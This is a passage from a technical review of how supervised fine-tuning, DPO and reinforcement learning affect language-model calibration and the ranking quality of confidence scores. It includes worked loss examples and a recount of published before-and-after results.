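H(P), the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

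Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 70% of a group of questions and "no" for the rest, and the model cannot tell the questions in the group apart. Its average loss is 0.61 if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, 0.76 at 0.9, and 1.39 at 0.99. Overconfidence raises the average loss because it adds more loss on the "no" questions than it removes on the "yes" questions.

Real models do not reach the lowest possible loss, so Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, use a weaker condition. They consider a family of fixed functions without sudden jumps that adjust a model's predictions, for example by lowering every 0.7 to 0.6. If no function in this family can reduce the loss by much, the model is close to calibrated. Conversely, if a model is nearly calibrated, these functions can reduce its loss only a little.

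### From tokens to meanings

A language model's training loss is computed on tokens, but users care about the meaning of its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and measure confidence in the most common answer with an agreement score, which is the share of samples in the largest group.

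Consider all the questions on which this confidence is c, and let a be the share of them on which the most common answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by e^τ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The average loss on these questions changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau)=\log\!\big(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\big)-a\,\tau .$$

At τ = 0 the slope of this function is c − a. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the slope is positive, so a negative τ reduces the loss. The best value, τ = −0.44, lowers the confidence to 0.6. If confidence and accuracy are equal, the slope is zero, and no τ reduces the loss because the curve is convex. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

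The proof does not show that training produces such a model. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no improvement undone that the model could easily learn. To make the adjustment above, a model has to change its token probabilities one at a time, starting with the first. The new probability of each token is proportional to

$$p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\big(1-g_i+g_i\,e^{\tau}\big),$$

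where g_i is the probability that an answer beginning with the tokens z₁ to z_i ends up in the largest group. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate g_i, even at the start of the answer. This should be possible for the capital of France. It is much harder for a mathematics problem that the model solves in writing, because the final answer depends on reasoning that it has not yet produced.

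Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, but base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the sampled answers.

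Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's own answers would be distributed. The models whose adapters predicted this best were also the best calibrated.

The theory also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss, but there is less evidence for SFT. In one comparison of three Mistral-7B models, the base model and its SFT version were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO.

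### Rewards and preferences

Suppose a model can give either of two answers, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If it gives the first answer with probability q, the expected reward is

$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q.$$

This is highest at q = 1, when the model always gives the first answer. It then assigns that answer a probability of 1, although the answer is right only 60% of the time. The maximum would still be at q = 1 if the two answers' chances of being right were 0.51 and 0.49. If the two answers appeared as targets 60% and 40% of the time, cross-entropy would instead be lowest at q = 0.6.

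Xie and colleagues describe how repeated updates move a model towards this extreme by concentrating nearly all the probability on answers with above-average reward. The common algorithms PPO and GRPO limit the size of each update, which slows the process but doesn't change the optimum. Many training recipes also penalise distance from a reference model, which does change the optimum. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to the reference probability times e^{r/β}, where r is the expected reward. If the reference model gives both answers 0.5 and β is 0.1, the first answer gets a probability of 0.88. This is less extreme, but it depends on the chosen β and still isn't the answer's accuracy.

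The same calculation applies to self-evaluation. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model earns 1 for a correct verdict, a model that says "Yes" with probability q earns qp + (1−q)(1−p) on average. It earns the most by always saying "Yes" when p is above 0.5 and never when p is below 0.5. Confidence then jumps from 0 to 1, much as Xie and colleagues observed in released models. Discrimination suffers too, because answers with a 55% and a 95% chance of being right both get a confidence of 1. The problem comes from this reward, and a reward for reporting p accurately would have a different optimum.

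DPO does use maximum likelihood, but it fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected one y_l, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and π_ref the reference model. If people prefer answer A to answer B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, and the loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown by a factor of 3^{1/β}. For β = 0.1 this factor is about 59,000, so two answers that started out equally probable end up at 0.99998 and 0.00002. The model has then fitted the preferences perfectly, but its answer probabilities match neither the preference rate nor the chance of being right. If every comparison favours A, the loss continues to fall as the ratio grows, with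 no limit.

Nakkiran and colleagues are more cautious than Xie and colleagues about DPO and reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after either method, but it does not rule it out.

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

The argument for SFT assumes unlimited data from the same distribution as the questions the model will later be asked. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand questions, each with one target answer, and training usually goes through it several times. The loss on these questions is lowest when every target has a probability of 1, and a large model can get close to this by memorising them. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to each training target and to each of its answers to new yes-or-no questions, but only 70% of the new answers are right, its loss is 0.01 on the training set and 1.39 on the new questions.

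For this reason, the theory refers to the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Developers of classifiers often keep training after the test loss has started to rise, because accuracy is still improving, while developers of language models stop earlier. When developers choose the number of fine-tuning epochs by accuracy, as they often do for classifiers, the theory no longer predicts calibration. In the measurements in the next section, average log-probabilities rise from epoch to epoch.

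Cross-entropy also rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. If 60% of the relevant training text repeats the myth about lightning, a model that matches the data will give the myth a probability of 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA does not meet their requirement that test questions resemble the training data, so poor calibration there would not contradict their theory.

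The targets can also be judgements of correctness. Xie and colleagues included self-evaluation questions in their SFT data, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. The maximum-likelihood argument then applies directly to the probability that an answer is right. Their finding that SFT improved both calibration and discrimination is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which only trains the model to reproduce answers.

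The loss also differs from correctness because it depends on wording. *Confident in a Confidence Score* describes SFT as concentrating the output distribution around a single target sequence. If the fine-tuning data always use the name "tungsten", the model that gave "Tungsten" a probability of about 0.5, "Wolfram" 0.3 and "Titanium" 0.2 may move to 0.8 for "Tungsten" and 0.2 for "Titanium". The probability of a correct meaning stays at 0.8 and semantic entropy is unchanged, but the probability of the answer as written rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

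This can help selective answering. Suppose another answer has only one natural wording and a probability of 0.6. Before fine-tuning, it outranks "Tungsten" at 0.5, although tungsten is more likely to be right. After fine-tuning, "Tungsten" ranks higher. Sharpening can also hurt, because it also raises the score of a wrong answer that has several wordings.

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, point out that a model can fail a strict test of sequence probabilities merely by writing longer answers than those in the data. They propose a test that ignores such differences by using a rating model to score how well an answer agrees with the model's other samples and with the reference answer. The model is calibrated if, on average, agreement with its other samples predicts agreement with the reference.

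Wang and Holmes used this test to compare Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning. Tian and colleagues had reported in 2023 that instruction tuning increased the ECE of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 on three sets of questions. Wang and Holmes found a much smaller increase on two of the three, with TruthfulQA again the exception. This suggests that part of the increase in the earlier study was due to wording, although the two studies also used different models. On all five sets that Wang and Holmes tested, selective answering was about as good after instruction tuning as before, or better.

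### Calibration and resolution

Even if SFT does produce calibrated scores, they may discriminate poorly. The Brier score, which depends on both properties, splits into parts that show them separately. Group the answers so that all n_k answers in group k have the same confidence c_k, and let a_k be the accuracy in that group and ā the accuracy overall. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a\,(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}} .$$

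Resolution is high when the score separates answers into groups with very different accuracies. The table shows four ways of scoring the same ten answers, six of which are right. In the two middle rows, four of the five higher-scoring answers are right, and so are two of the five lower-scoring ones.

| Confidence scores | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
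| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 for five, 0.94 for five | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four rows are perfectly calibrated, yet their AUROCs range from chance to perfect. The third row has the worst Brier score but ranks the answers just as well as the second row does.

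Błasiok and colleagues' condition does not distinguish the calibrated rows from one another, because it covers only functions of the existing score. Such a function can change 0.98 to 0.8, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if they all score 0.6. That requires information beyond the score. Using this information would raise resolution and so lower the cross-entropy loss, but the calibration results do not guarantee that training will produce a model that uses it.

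Accuracy also affects the Brier score. When accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the base uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so the Brier score can improve considerably after fine-tuning even if calibration and resolution do not.

### How correcting mistakes can lower AUROC

Fine-tuning can also change AUROC without changing how well the confidence score separates the remaining mistakes from right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Of the 50 wrong answers, 30 score below every right answer. The other 20 score like right answers, so a right answer scores higher than one of them half the time. AUROC is then (30 + 20 × ½)/50 = 0.80.

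Training now corrects 25 of the 30 low-scoring mistakes, and the corrected answers score like the other right answers. The model then has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Of the wrong answers, 5 score low and 20 score like right answers, so AUROC falls to (5 + 20 × ½)/25 = 0.60.

Yet the system has improved at every level of coverage. Before training, 70 answers scored high and 20 of them were wrong, so the expected selective risk at 50% coverage was 20/70, or 28.6%. After training, 95 answers score high and 20 of them are wrong, so the risk at the same coverage is 20/95, or 21.1%. If the tolerated error rate is 25%, no threshold met it before training, whereas the trained system can answer all 100 questions and stay within it.

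The fall in AUROC reflects a real change, since the score now detects only 5 of 25 mistakes, compared with 30 of 50 before training. The share fell because the 25 mistakes that training removed were all easy to detect. The 20 that were hard to detect remain, and they are no harder to detect than before.

Other changes would have different effects on the same 100 answers:

| What training does | Accuracy | AUROC | Risk at 50% coverage |
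|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 50% | 0.80 | 28.6% |
| Corrects 25 low-scoring mistakes | 75% | 0.60 | 21.1% |
| Makes 20 low-scoring mistakes score like right answers | 50% | 0.60 | 44.4% |
| Corrects 15 high-scoring mistakes | 65% | 0.93 | 7.1% |

The systems in the second and third rows have the same AUROC, but one has become safer to use and the other much more dangerous. The difference shows in their accuracy and their risk at a fixed coverage.

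It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. *Confident in a Confidence Score* examines pairs of answers that the confidence score ordered correctly at one epoch and wrongly at the next. In each pair, either the confidence order or the quality order had reversed while the other stayed the same. With average token log-probability as the score, confidence reversals were more common in 10 of the 18 model-task combinations, but quality reversals were more common on all three tasks for the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

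These pairs show that the ranking can get worse because the answers change, even when the order of the scores stays the same. They do not directly measure the effect in the example, where correcting a mistake makes two answers equally good rather than reversing their order.

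## Before-and-after measurements of supervised fine-tuning

A before-and-after study scores a model's answers to test questions, fine-tunes the model, and then scores its answers to the same questions. Both versions share the same architecture and earlier training, so differences in these cannot distort the comparison as they do between released models. One of the largest such studies is *Confident in a Confidence Score*, which Lorenzo Jaime Flores, Cesare Spinoso di-Piano and Jackie Cheung published in April 2026 and later revised. They conclude that fine-tuning worsens the ranking of answers about as often as it improves it, and that the untuned model cannot be used to predict which will happen. However, the counts behind this conclusion mix scores that measure confidence with scores that measure doubt, and their tables support a result more favourable to fine-tuning.

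### Six models and twelve scores

Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung fine-tuned the small models BART and Flan-T5, and the larger models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen 2.5 14B. The tasks were English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and mathematics problems (GSM8K). They used 10,000 training examples for translation, 10,000 for SQuAD and 7,000 for GSM8K. They stopped training when performance on 100 validation examples had not improved for two epochs (passes over the training data). They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

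They computed twelve scores for each answer. Two are the average token log-probability and the average token entropy. Three come from beam search: the ratio score that Flores and colleagues used in 2025, the total probability of the best candidates, and a weighted average of the candidates' log-probabilities. Four come from three runs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that the model can give different answers to the same question. These four are the average token entropy, the KL divergence between the runs, and two measures of overlap in the answers' wording, BLEU and METEOR. The remaining three, called CoCoA, multiply a token-based score by a measure of disagreement between answers.

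PRR then measured how well each score ranked the answers by quality. Quality meant character overlap with the reference for translation, word overlap for SQuAD, and exact match for GSM8K. Six models, three tasks and twelve scores give 216 combinations. The paper reports that PRR was worse for the fully trained models than for the untuned ones in 112 combinations (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant).

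Untuned models often continue the text instead of doing the task, so their scores may not mean much. The paper therefore also compares the models after one epoch with the same models at the end of training, and finds 110 deteriorations, two of them significant.

### Recounting with the signs reversed

Seven of the twelve scores increase with uncertainty: the two entropies, the BLEU variance, the KL divergence and the three CoCoA scores. For these, a fall in PRR is an improvement, but the counts appear to include every fall as a deterioration.

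This way of counting produces a nearly even split whatever fine-tuning does. If all twelve scores ranked answers better after training, PRR would fall in 7 × 18 = 126 cases and rise in 90, and those counts would be reversed if all twelve ranked answers worse. The published split of 112 to 104 lies between these two results, so it gives almost no evidence of whether the rankings improved.

The table recounts the paper's published changes with the signs reversed. These counts do not appear in the paper. They cover 189 of the 216 combinations, leaving out the CoCoA scores for the two Gemma models and Qwen.

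| Task | Untuned to end: better | Untuned to end: worse | Epoch one to end: better | Epoch one to end: worse | Epoch one to end: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 54 | 9 | 52 | 10 | 1 |
| SQuAD | 62 | 1 | 35 | 26 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 14 | 49 | 54 | 8 | 1 |
| All three | 130 | 59 | 141 | 44 | 4 |

Even if all 27 omitted changes were losses, only 86 scores would rank answers worse than before training, fewer than the published 112. Counting raw falls in PRR instead gives 92 among these 189 combinations, which is consistent with the published figure.

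The recount treats METEOR as a confidence score. The appendix describes it as a variance, but its formula averages the similarity between answers, and its results move in the same direction as those of token probability. Treating it as a dispersion score would lower total improvements from 130 to 124. A few very small changes may also be in the wrong column, because reversing a score does not exactly reverse its PRR when answers can be partly right.

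On SQuAD, training improved the ranking in 62 of 63 cases. The PRR of average token probability rose by 0.626 for BART, 0.574 for Gemma 2 2B, and 0.081 to 0.128 for the other four models. The only decline, for KL divergence on Flan-T5, was smaller than the variation between seeds. On translation, the rankings from every counted score also improved for five models but got worse for Gemma 2 9B.

The losses on GSM8K probably come from how PRR is computed when a model gets every answer wrong. In the appendix, each untuned model has the same PRR on GSM8K for all twelve scores, apart from the sign, and for every seed. The value is 0 for four of the models and 0.5 or −0.5 for the other two. Twelve different scores are very unlikely to rank 1,000 answers equally well. But if every answer is wrong, the ideal order is no better than a random one, so the denominator of PRR is zero and the software has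 to return some fixed value. For BART and Flan-T5, the changes on GSM8K are all between 0.467 and 0.484 in size, which suggests that these models also started from such a value. These changes cannot show whether training improved or worsened a ranking.

Part of the gain over the untuned models on SQuAD may simply come from learning the task, because a model that does not yet answer the question has little chance of ranking its answers well. The comparison with epoch one avoids this problem because the model has already learned the format by then. In that comparison, the ranking still improved in 141 cases and worsened in 44, but most of these changes were small, and the paper found hardly any that were significant.

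Llama on SQuAD is the clearest exception. All twelve scores ranked its answers worse at the end of training than after the first epoch. The PRR of token probability fell by 0.115, and that of the beam ratio by 0.334. The PRR of token probability still ended 0.081 higher than for the untuned model, so it must have risen by about 0.20 in the first epoch and then lost more than half of that gain.

The appendix also lists PRR before training, after one epoch and at the end, and these values cast some doubt on the results because they do not match the published changes. For Llama's token probability on SQuAD, the values are 0.068, −0.381 and −0.275, which would mean a large loss in the first epoch and then a partial recovery, the opposite of what the published changes show. The two sets of figures also conflict on whether token probability improved on SQuAD for Flan-T5 and Gemma 2 2B.

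The two sets of figures agree better for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen. For example, the appendix shows the PRR of Qwen's dropout entropy on SQuAD rising from 0.727 to 0.943, a gain of 0.216, while the table of changes lists −0.216. The appendix seems to have already reversed the sign of this score, which supports reading the negative change as an improvement. But it also lists a strongly negative PRR for Qwen's token probability on the same questions, so its signs are not consistent either. The recount shows that the published totals are wrong for their stated purpose, but not which of the two conflicting sets of figures is correct.

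### The number of epochs and examples

Rankings can change considerably from one epoch to the next. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that PRR fell by up to 0.290 between consecutive epochs. For average token probability on SQuAD, the largest fall ranged from 0.029 for Flan-T5 to 0.200 for Gemma 2 2B. Which confidence score works best can also change during training. When Qwen was fine-tuned to translate, the beam ratio did well in the first epochs, but the total probability of the best candidates did better later.

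This matters because developers usually decide when to stop training based on answer quality. In these experiments, the stopping rule used performance on 100 validation examples and did not favour epochs with a good ranking. A developer planning to use selective answering can measure PRR or the risk at the intended coverage on the same validation set. With so few examples, however, the measurement would be noisy, especially for an accurate model, which would make few mistakes on them.

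The researchers also compared training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. After ten epochs, PRR differed significantly between these sizes in 31 of the 216 combinations. But larger sets also mean more updates to the model. At the study's batch size of 8, ten epochs take about 125 updates with 100 examples and 2,500 with 2,000.

To separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length, they repeated the comparison with 2,500 updates in every case. Significant differences then remained in 13 of the 216 combinations. Training length therefore seems to explain part of the effect of dataset size. But with equal numbers of updates, the model sees each example about 200 times in a set of 100 and only ten times in a set of 2,000. The remaining differences could come from the smaller variety of examples in the smaller sets or from the model memorising them.

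### Higher scores and changed rankings

Average token log-probability tends to rise during fine-tuning. Between consecutive epochs, it rose for 51% to 68% of test answers, depending on the model and task. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) similarly finds that, for nearly all models and tasks, instruction-tuned models had lower uncertainty than their base versions, both per token and about the output as a whole.

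Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung argue that this makes token probabilities overconfident. They call an answer relatively overconfident if its score rose between the first epoch and the end of training while its quality fell, and relatively underconfident if its score fell while its quality rose. On SQuAD, overconfident changes were more common than underconfident ones for five of the six models. Llama had by far the most overconfident changes, with 51% of its answers becoming relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. The exception was Flan-T5, with 2% and 16%.

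This definition compares an answer only with the earlier answer to the same question. If training raises every score by 0.2 and makes one answer slightly worse, that answer counts as relatively overconfident even though its rank by score has not changed. The measure is therefore better evidence that scores rose overall than that they became worse at separating better answers from worse ones.

A table of changes between consecutive epochs has a similar limitation. For BART on SQuAD, 45.5% of the changes combine a higher score with no improvement in quality. The paper takes this to mean that quality often decreases, but the figure also includes answers whose score rose while their quality stayed the same. An answer that was right before and after cannot improve, and a higher score for it is harmless or even useful.

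For the BLEU variance between dropout runs, the paper reports the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence. This variance rises when the model's answers disagree more, yet the paper's formula defines it as confidence. If the analysis used it without reversing the sign, the cases described as underconfident were overconfident.

The paper's analysis of pairs, described in the previous section, comes closer to measuring the ranking itself. But it counts only the pairs that training put in the wrong order, not those it corrected. If training corrects enough pairs, the ranking can improve overall even though many others change from right to wrong.

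The published proportions for the largest models also have problems. Token probability and BLEU variance have identical proportions for Gemma 2 9B on all three tasks, and for Qwen on SQuAD and GSM8K, which is very unlikely for two such different scores. Gemma's four proportions on GSM8K also add up to 1.06 instead of 1. The finding that quality reversals dominate in the two largest models therefore needs checking against the original data.

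When a confidence reversal put a pair in the wrong order, the quality of the relevant answer had often not changed. This was true of 80% to 90% of such pairs for BART on SQuAD, and of up to 99.9% on GSM8K. But the share was at most 16% for Llama on SQuAD, and below 1% in one epoch. The very high figures for BART and Flan-T5 on GSM8K are less surprising because answer quality there can only be 0 or 1 and rarely changed.

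The paper suggests that similarity to the training data explains some of these shifts, since a model may become more confident on familiar-looking questions without becoming more accurate. For BART and Flan-T5 only, the researchers used the models' internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to its closest training example, then checked whether more similar questions received higher token probabilities. For BART, the correlations were between 0.098 and 0.208 on SQuAD and between 0.121 and 0.323 on GSM8K, where 1 would be a perfect relation. For Flan-T5, they were slightly negative on GSM8K and always negative on translation. Similarity may therefore have some influence, but it cannot explain most of the changes.

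### The test on TruthfulQA

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also tests whether the scores can pick out correct answers on TruthfulQA. The researchers kept only questions whose answers are entities, split them into training, validation and test sets, and fine-tuned each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether the models' answers matched the reference answers. The paper states that AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases, but its table shows 37 falls, 34 rises and one tie.

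These counts again mix confidence scores and dispersion scores. In this table, the weighted average from beam search also behaves like a dispersion score, because its AUROC and that of the total beam probability add up to about 1. Reversing the sign of all the dispersion scores gives 39 improvements and 32 losses. Unlike on SQuAD, the corrected results show no general improvement, but they do differ between models. Gemma 2 9B improves on ten scores, and Qwen gets worse on eleven.

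The two token scores are the easiest to interpret. The table gives their AUROC, with entropy converted to confidence. For BART and Gemma 2 2B, the "before" values come from models already trained for one epoch.

| Model | Token probability: before | Token probability: after | Token entropy, reversed: before | Token entropy, reversed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | .563 | .639 | .546 | .670 |
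| Flan-T5 | .545 | .610 | .508 | .632 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .532 | .465 | .542 | .488 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .455 | .530 | .484 | .551 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .399 | .517 | .407 | .530 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | .687 | .553 | .683 | .539 |

Both scores improved for four models and got worse for Llama and Qwen. Only Qwen had a clearly useful ranking before training, and training removed most of that usefulness. Gemma 2 9B's ranking improved from worse than chance to about chance, so neither version would be useful as a filter. After training, these scores were between 0.46 and 0.56 for all four larger models.

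The test set was small, since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions before filtering and splitting. If it had 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the AUROC of a confidence score unrelated to correctness would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. A change of 0.07, such as Llama's, could then easily be chance, while Qwen's fall of 0.13 would be harder to attribute to chance. The paper does not report how accuracy changed, so some of the falls could also have occurred because fine-tuning corrected the mistakes that were easiest to detect.

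The test also helps in interpreting the lightning example, in which the confidence score rose from 0.39 to 0.70. For this test, the researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, using its lowest and highest values on the test set. This does not affect AUROC. But if they rescaled the scores separately before and after training, 0.39 and 0.70 are on different scales, and the rise does not show how much the model's confidence increased.

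### Starting from models that can already answer

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, avoided the problem of untuned models not doing the task by starting with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model separately on TriviaQA (without documents), NQ-Open (search questions) and SQuAD, and tested it on questions from the same dataset.

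The study compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes them and trains small additional matrices. It also tested two LoRA variants, DoRA and PiSSA. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and its grades matched those of a five-person panel on 99 of 100 TriviaQA answers. The study ranked the answers by each of seven scores, three of which were based on ten samples per question.

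The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA for three of the scores. Hu and colleagues measured how well each score detects wrong answers, which gives the same AUROC as detecting right answers with a confidence score.

| Model | Semantic entropy: before | LoRA | Full | Answer probability: before | LoRA | Full | Token entropy: before | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | .815 | .853 | .887 | .815 | .866 | .882 | .846 | .830 | .811 |
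| Qwen 2.5 3B | .832 | .869 | .890 | .813 | .897 | .902 | .832 | .815 | .824 |
| Mistral 7B | .787 | .879 | .842 | .757 | .869 | .833 | .740 | .782 | .743 |

Fine-tuning made semantic entropy and the probability of the whole answer better confidence measures for all three models. It made average token entropy a worse measure for Llama and Qwen and a better one for Mistral. Full fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 5 to 14 percentage points and that of answer probability by 5 to 13 across all nine combinations of model and dataset. The AUROC of average token entropy fell in three combinations and rose in the other six, by up to 11 points.

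Fine-tuning can change which score is worth using. For Qwen on TriviaQA, answer probability ranked sixth of the seven scores before training and first after full fine-tuning, with an AUROC of .902. It also requires no extra samples. Token entropy ranked answers better than answer probability on the untuned model, so someone who chose it for that reason would have the weaker of the two scores after training.

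Accuracy rose much less than AUROC. With LoRA and its variants, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.1 points on TriviaQA, 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD. The fine-tuned models therefore got nearly as many questions wrong as before, but most confidence scores separated wrong answers from right ones better. This agrees with the direction of the corrected SQuAD results in *Confident in a Confidence Score* and with the AUROC gain Xie and colleagues found after SFT that included judgements of correctness.

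Hu and colleagues' statement that LoRA and its variants consistently improve agreement and probability scores refers to averages over the three methods, and not every method improved every score. On SQuAD, PiSSA lowered the AUROC of Llama's sample-similarity score from .713 to .669, although the average change across the three methods was still positive. The estimates for SQuAD are also the least certain. The models answered about 90% of its questions correctly, which leaves few mistakes to rank, and for some fine-tuned versions the result varied by more than 0.05 between seeds.

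Part of the gain could come from shorter, more uniform answers, which a prompt might produce without training. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding examples of short answers to the untuned Llama model's prompt. The examples made all seven scores worse at ranking answers on NQ-Open and TriviaQA. On SQuAD, all seven improved, and four did better than after full fine-tuning. Token entropy rose from .638 to .770 with the prompt and to .744 with training. The NQ-Open and TriviaQA results therefore support an effect of training itself, but a good prompt can achieve much of the gain on SQuAD.

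Hu and colleagues trained a new probe on the activations of each version of the model, with mixed results. Fine-tuning with LoRA and its variants improved the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA for all three models, though only by about 0.001 for Mistral. On NQ-Open, every method lowered AUROC for all three models, for example from 0.775 to 0.728 for Mistral with LoRA. Better separation in the answers therefore does not mean that correctness has become easier to predict from the model's activations.

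*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found smaller gains. It used standard SFT with LoRA as a baseline for its own training methods and measured semantic entropy on the same three datasets.

| Model | TriviaQA: before | TriviaQA: after | SQuAD: before | SQuAD: after | NQ-Open: before | NQ-Open: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | .745 | .748 | .708 | .749 | .657 | .660 |
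| Llama 3 8B | .778 | .775 | .705 | .720 | .676 | .745 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .732 | .803 | .692 | .707 | .715 | .720 |

AUROC rose in eight of the nine cases, and the average change across all nine was an increase of 0.024. Four of the changes were no larger than 0.005, and the results include no measure of variation, so the smallest changes may be noise. Li and colleagues trained for four epochs, while Hu and colleagues trained for one, at a fifth of the learning rate. Heavier training may have reversed part of an early gain, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.1 on SQuAD. But the two studies also used different models and grading methods, so the comparison does not establish this.

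Li and colleagues also found that, before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. Semantic entropy is zero for these errors, as it is for right answers that the model always repeats, so no threshold on semantic entropy can withhold the errors without also withholding those right answers. Ordinary fine-tuning could increase the number of such errors by making outputs more uniform, even if it improves the ranking of the others.

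### Questions outside the training data

The gains in ranking come from tests on questions like those in the training data. There is less evidence about other kinds of questions, and most of it concerns the level of the confidence scores.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured models' stated confidence on TruthfulQA after training them on other tasks. The Brier score generally got worse with all the training methods tested. In one setting, it worsened by 14.7 points with standard SFT and by 9.1 points with a method that adjusts the learning rate according to the loss, which kept competitive accuracy on the target task.

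The Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, and these figures do not show whether either got worse. Overconfidence alone could explain the worse score. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and raises its stated confidence from 60% to 98% for every answer, its score worsens by 14 points.

Fine-tuning in one language can also raise confidence in others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* examined two benchmarks, one covering 29 languages and the other 42. After instruction tuning on data in widely used languages, the models' confidence could rise considerably even in languages with little training data, while accuracy improved only marginally or not at all. This mismatch worsens calibration, but the results give little information about how confidence ranks the answers within any one language.

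*Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) found that Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with LoRA became overconfident when the test data came from a different domain than the training data, especially for predictions with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. One test trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then evaluated it on a different collection of sentence pairs. Temperature scaling corrected the confidence level fairly well when the new domain was known, but it needed refitting for each domain.

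The effect may depend on what the model knew before training, which *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links to poor calibration after fine-tuning. Its experiments use four instruction-tuned models, both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and tests outside the training domain, such as the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Easy. They measure accuracy and ECE, so they do not show whether the models' remaining mistakes became harder to detect.

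When a system receives both familiar and unfamiliar questions, higher confidence scores on only the unfamiliar ones can harm selective answering, as in Kamath and colleagues' experiment with a mix of reading comprehension questions. A before-and-after test that uses only questions from the training domain would miss this harm.

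## Comparisons between training methods

Studies such as *Confident in a Confidence Score* train a model by one method, so they cannot separate the effect of that method from the effect of further training in general. Separating the two requires training copies of one model on the same data by different methods. Xie and colleagues did this to test their theory that supervised fine-tuning gives calibrated scores while reinforcement learning and DPO give overconfident ones.

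### Three copies of Qwen3-4B

They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. The training data consisted of 5,000 examples from the training set of each of the seven tasks on which they had measured released models. Each run took 1,600 steps. The GRPO reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As before, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label on four tasks and self-evaluation on the other three. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

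| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | .806 | .163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | .879 | .034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | .809 | .135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | .785 | .117 |

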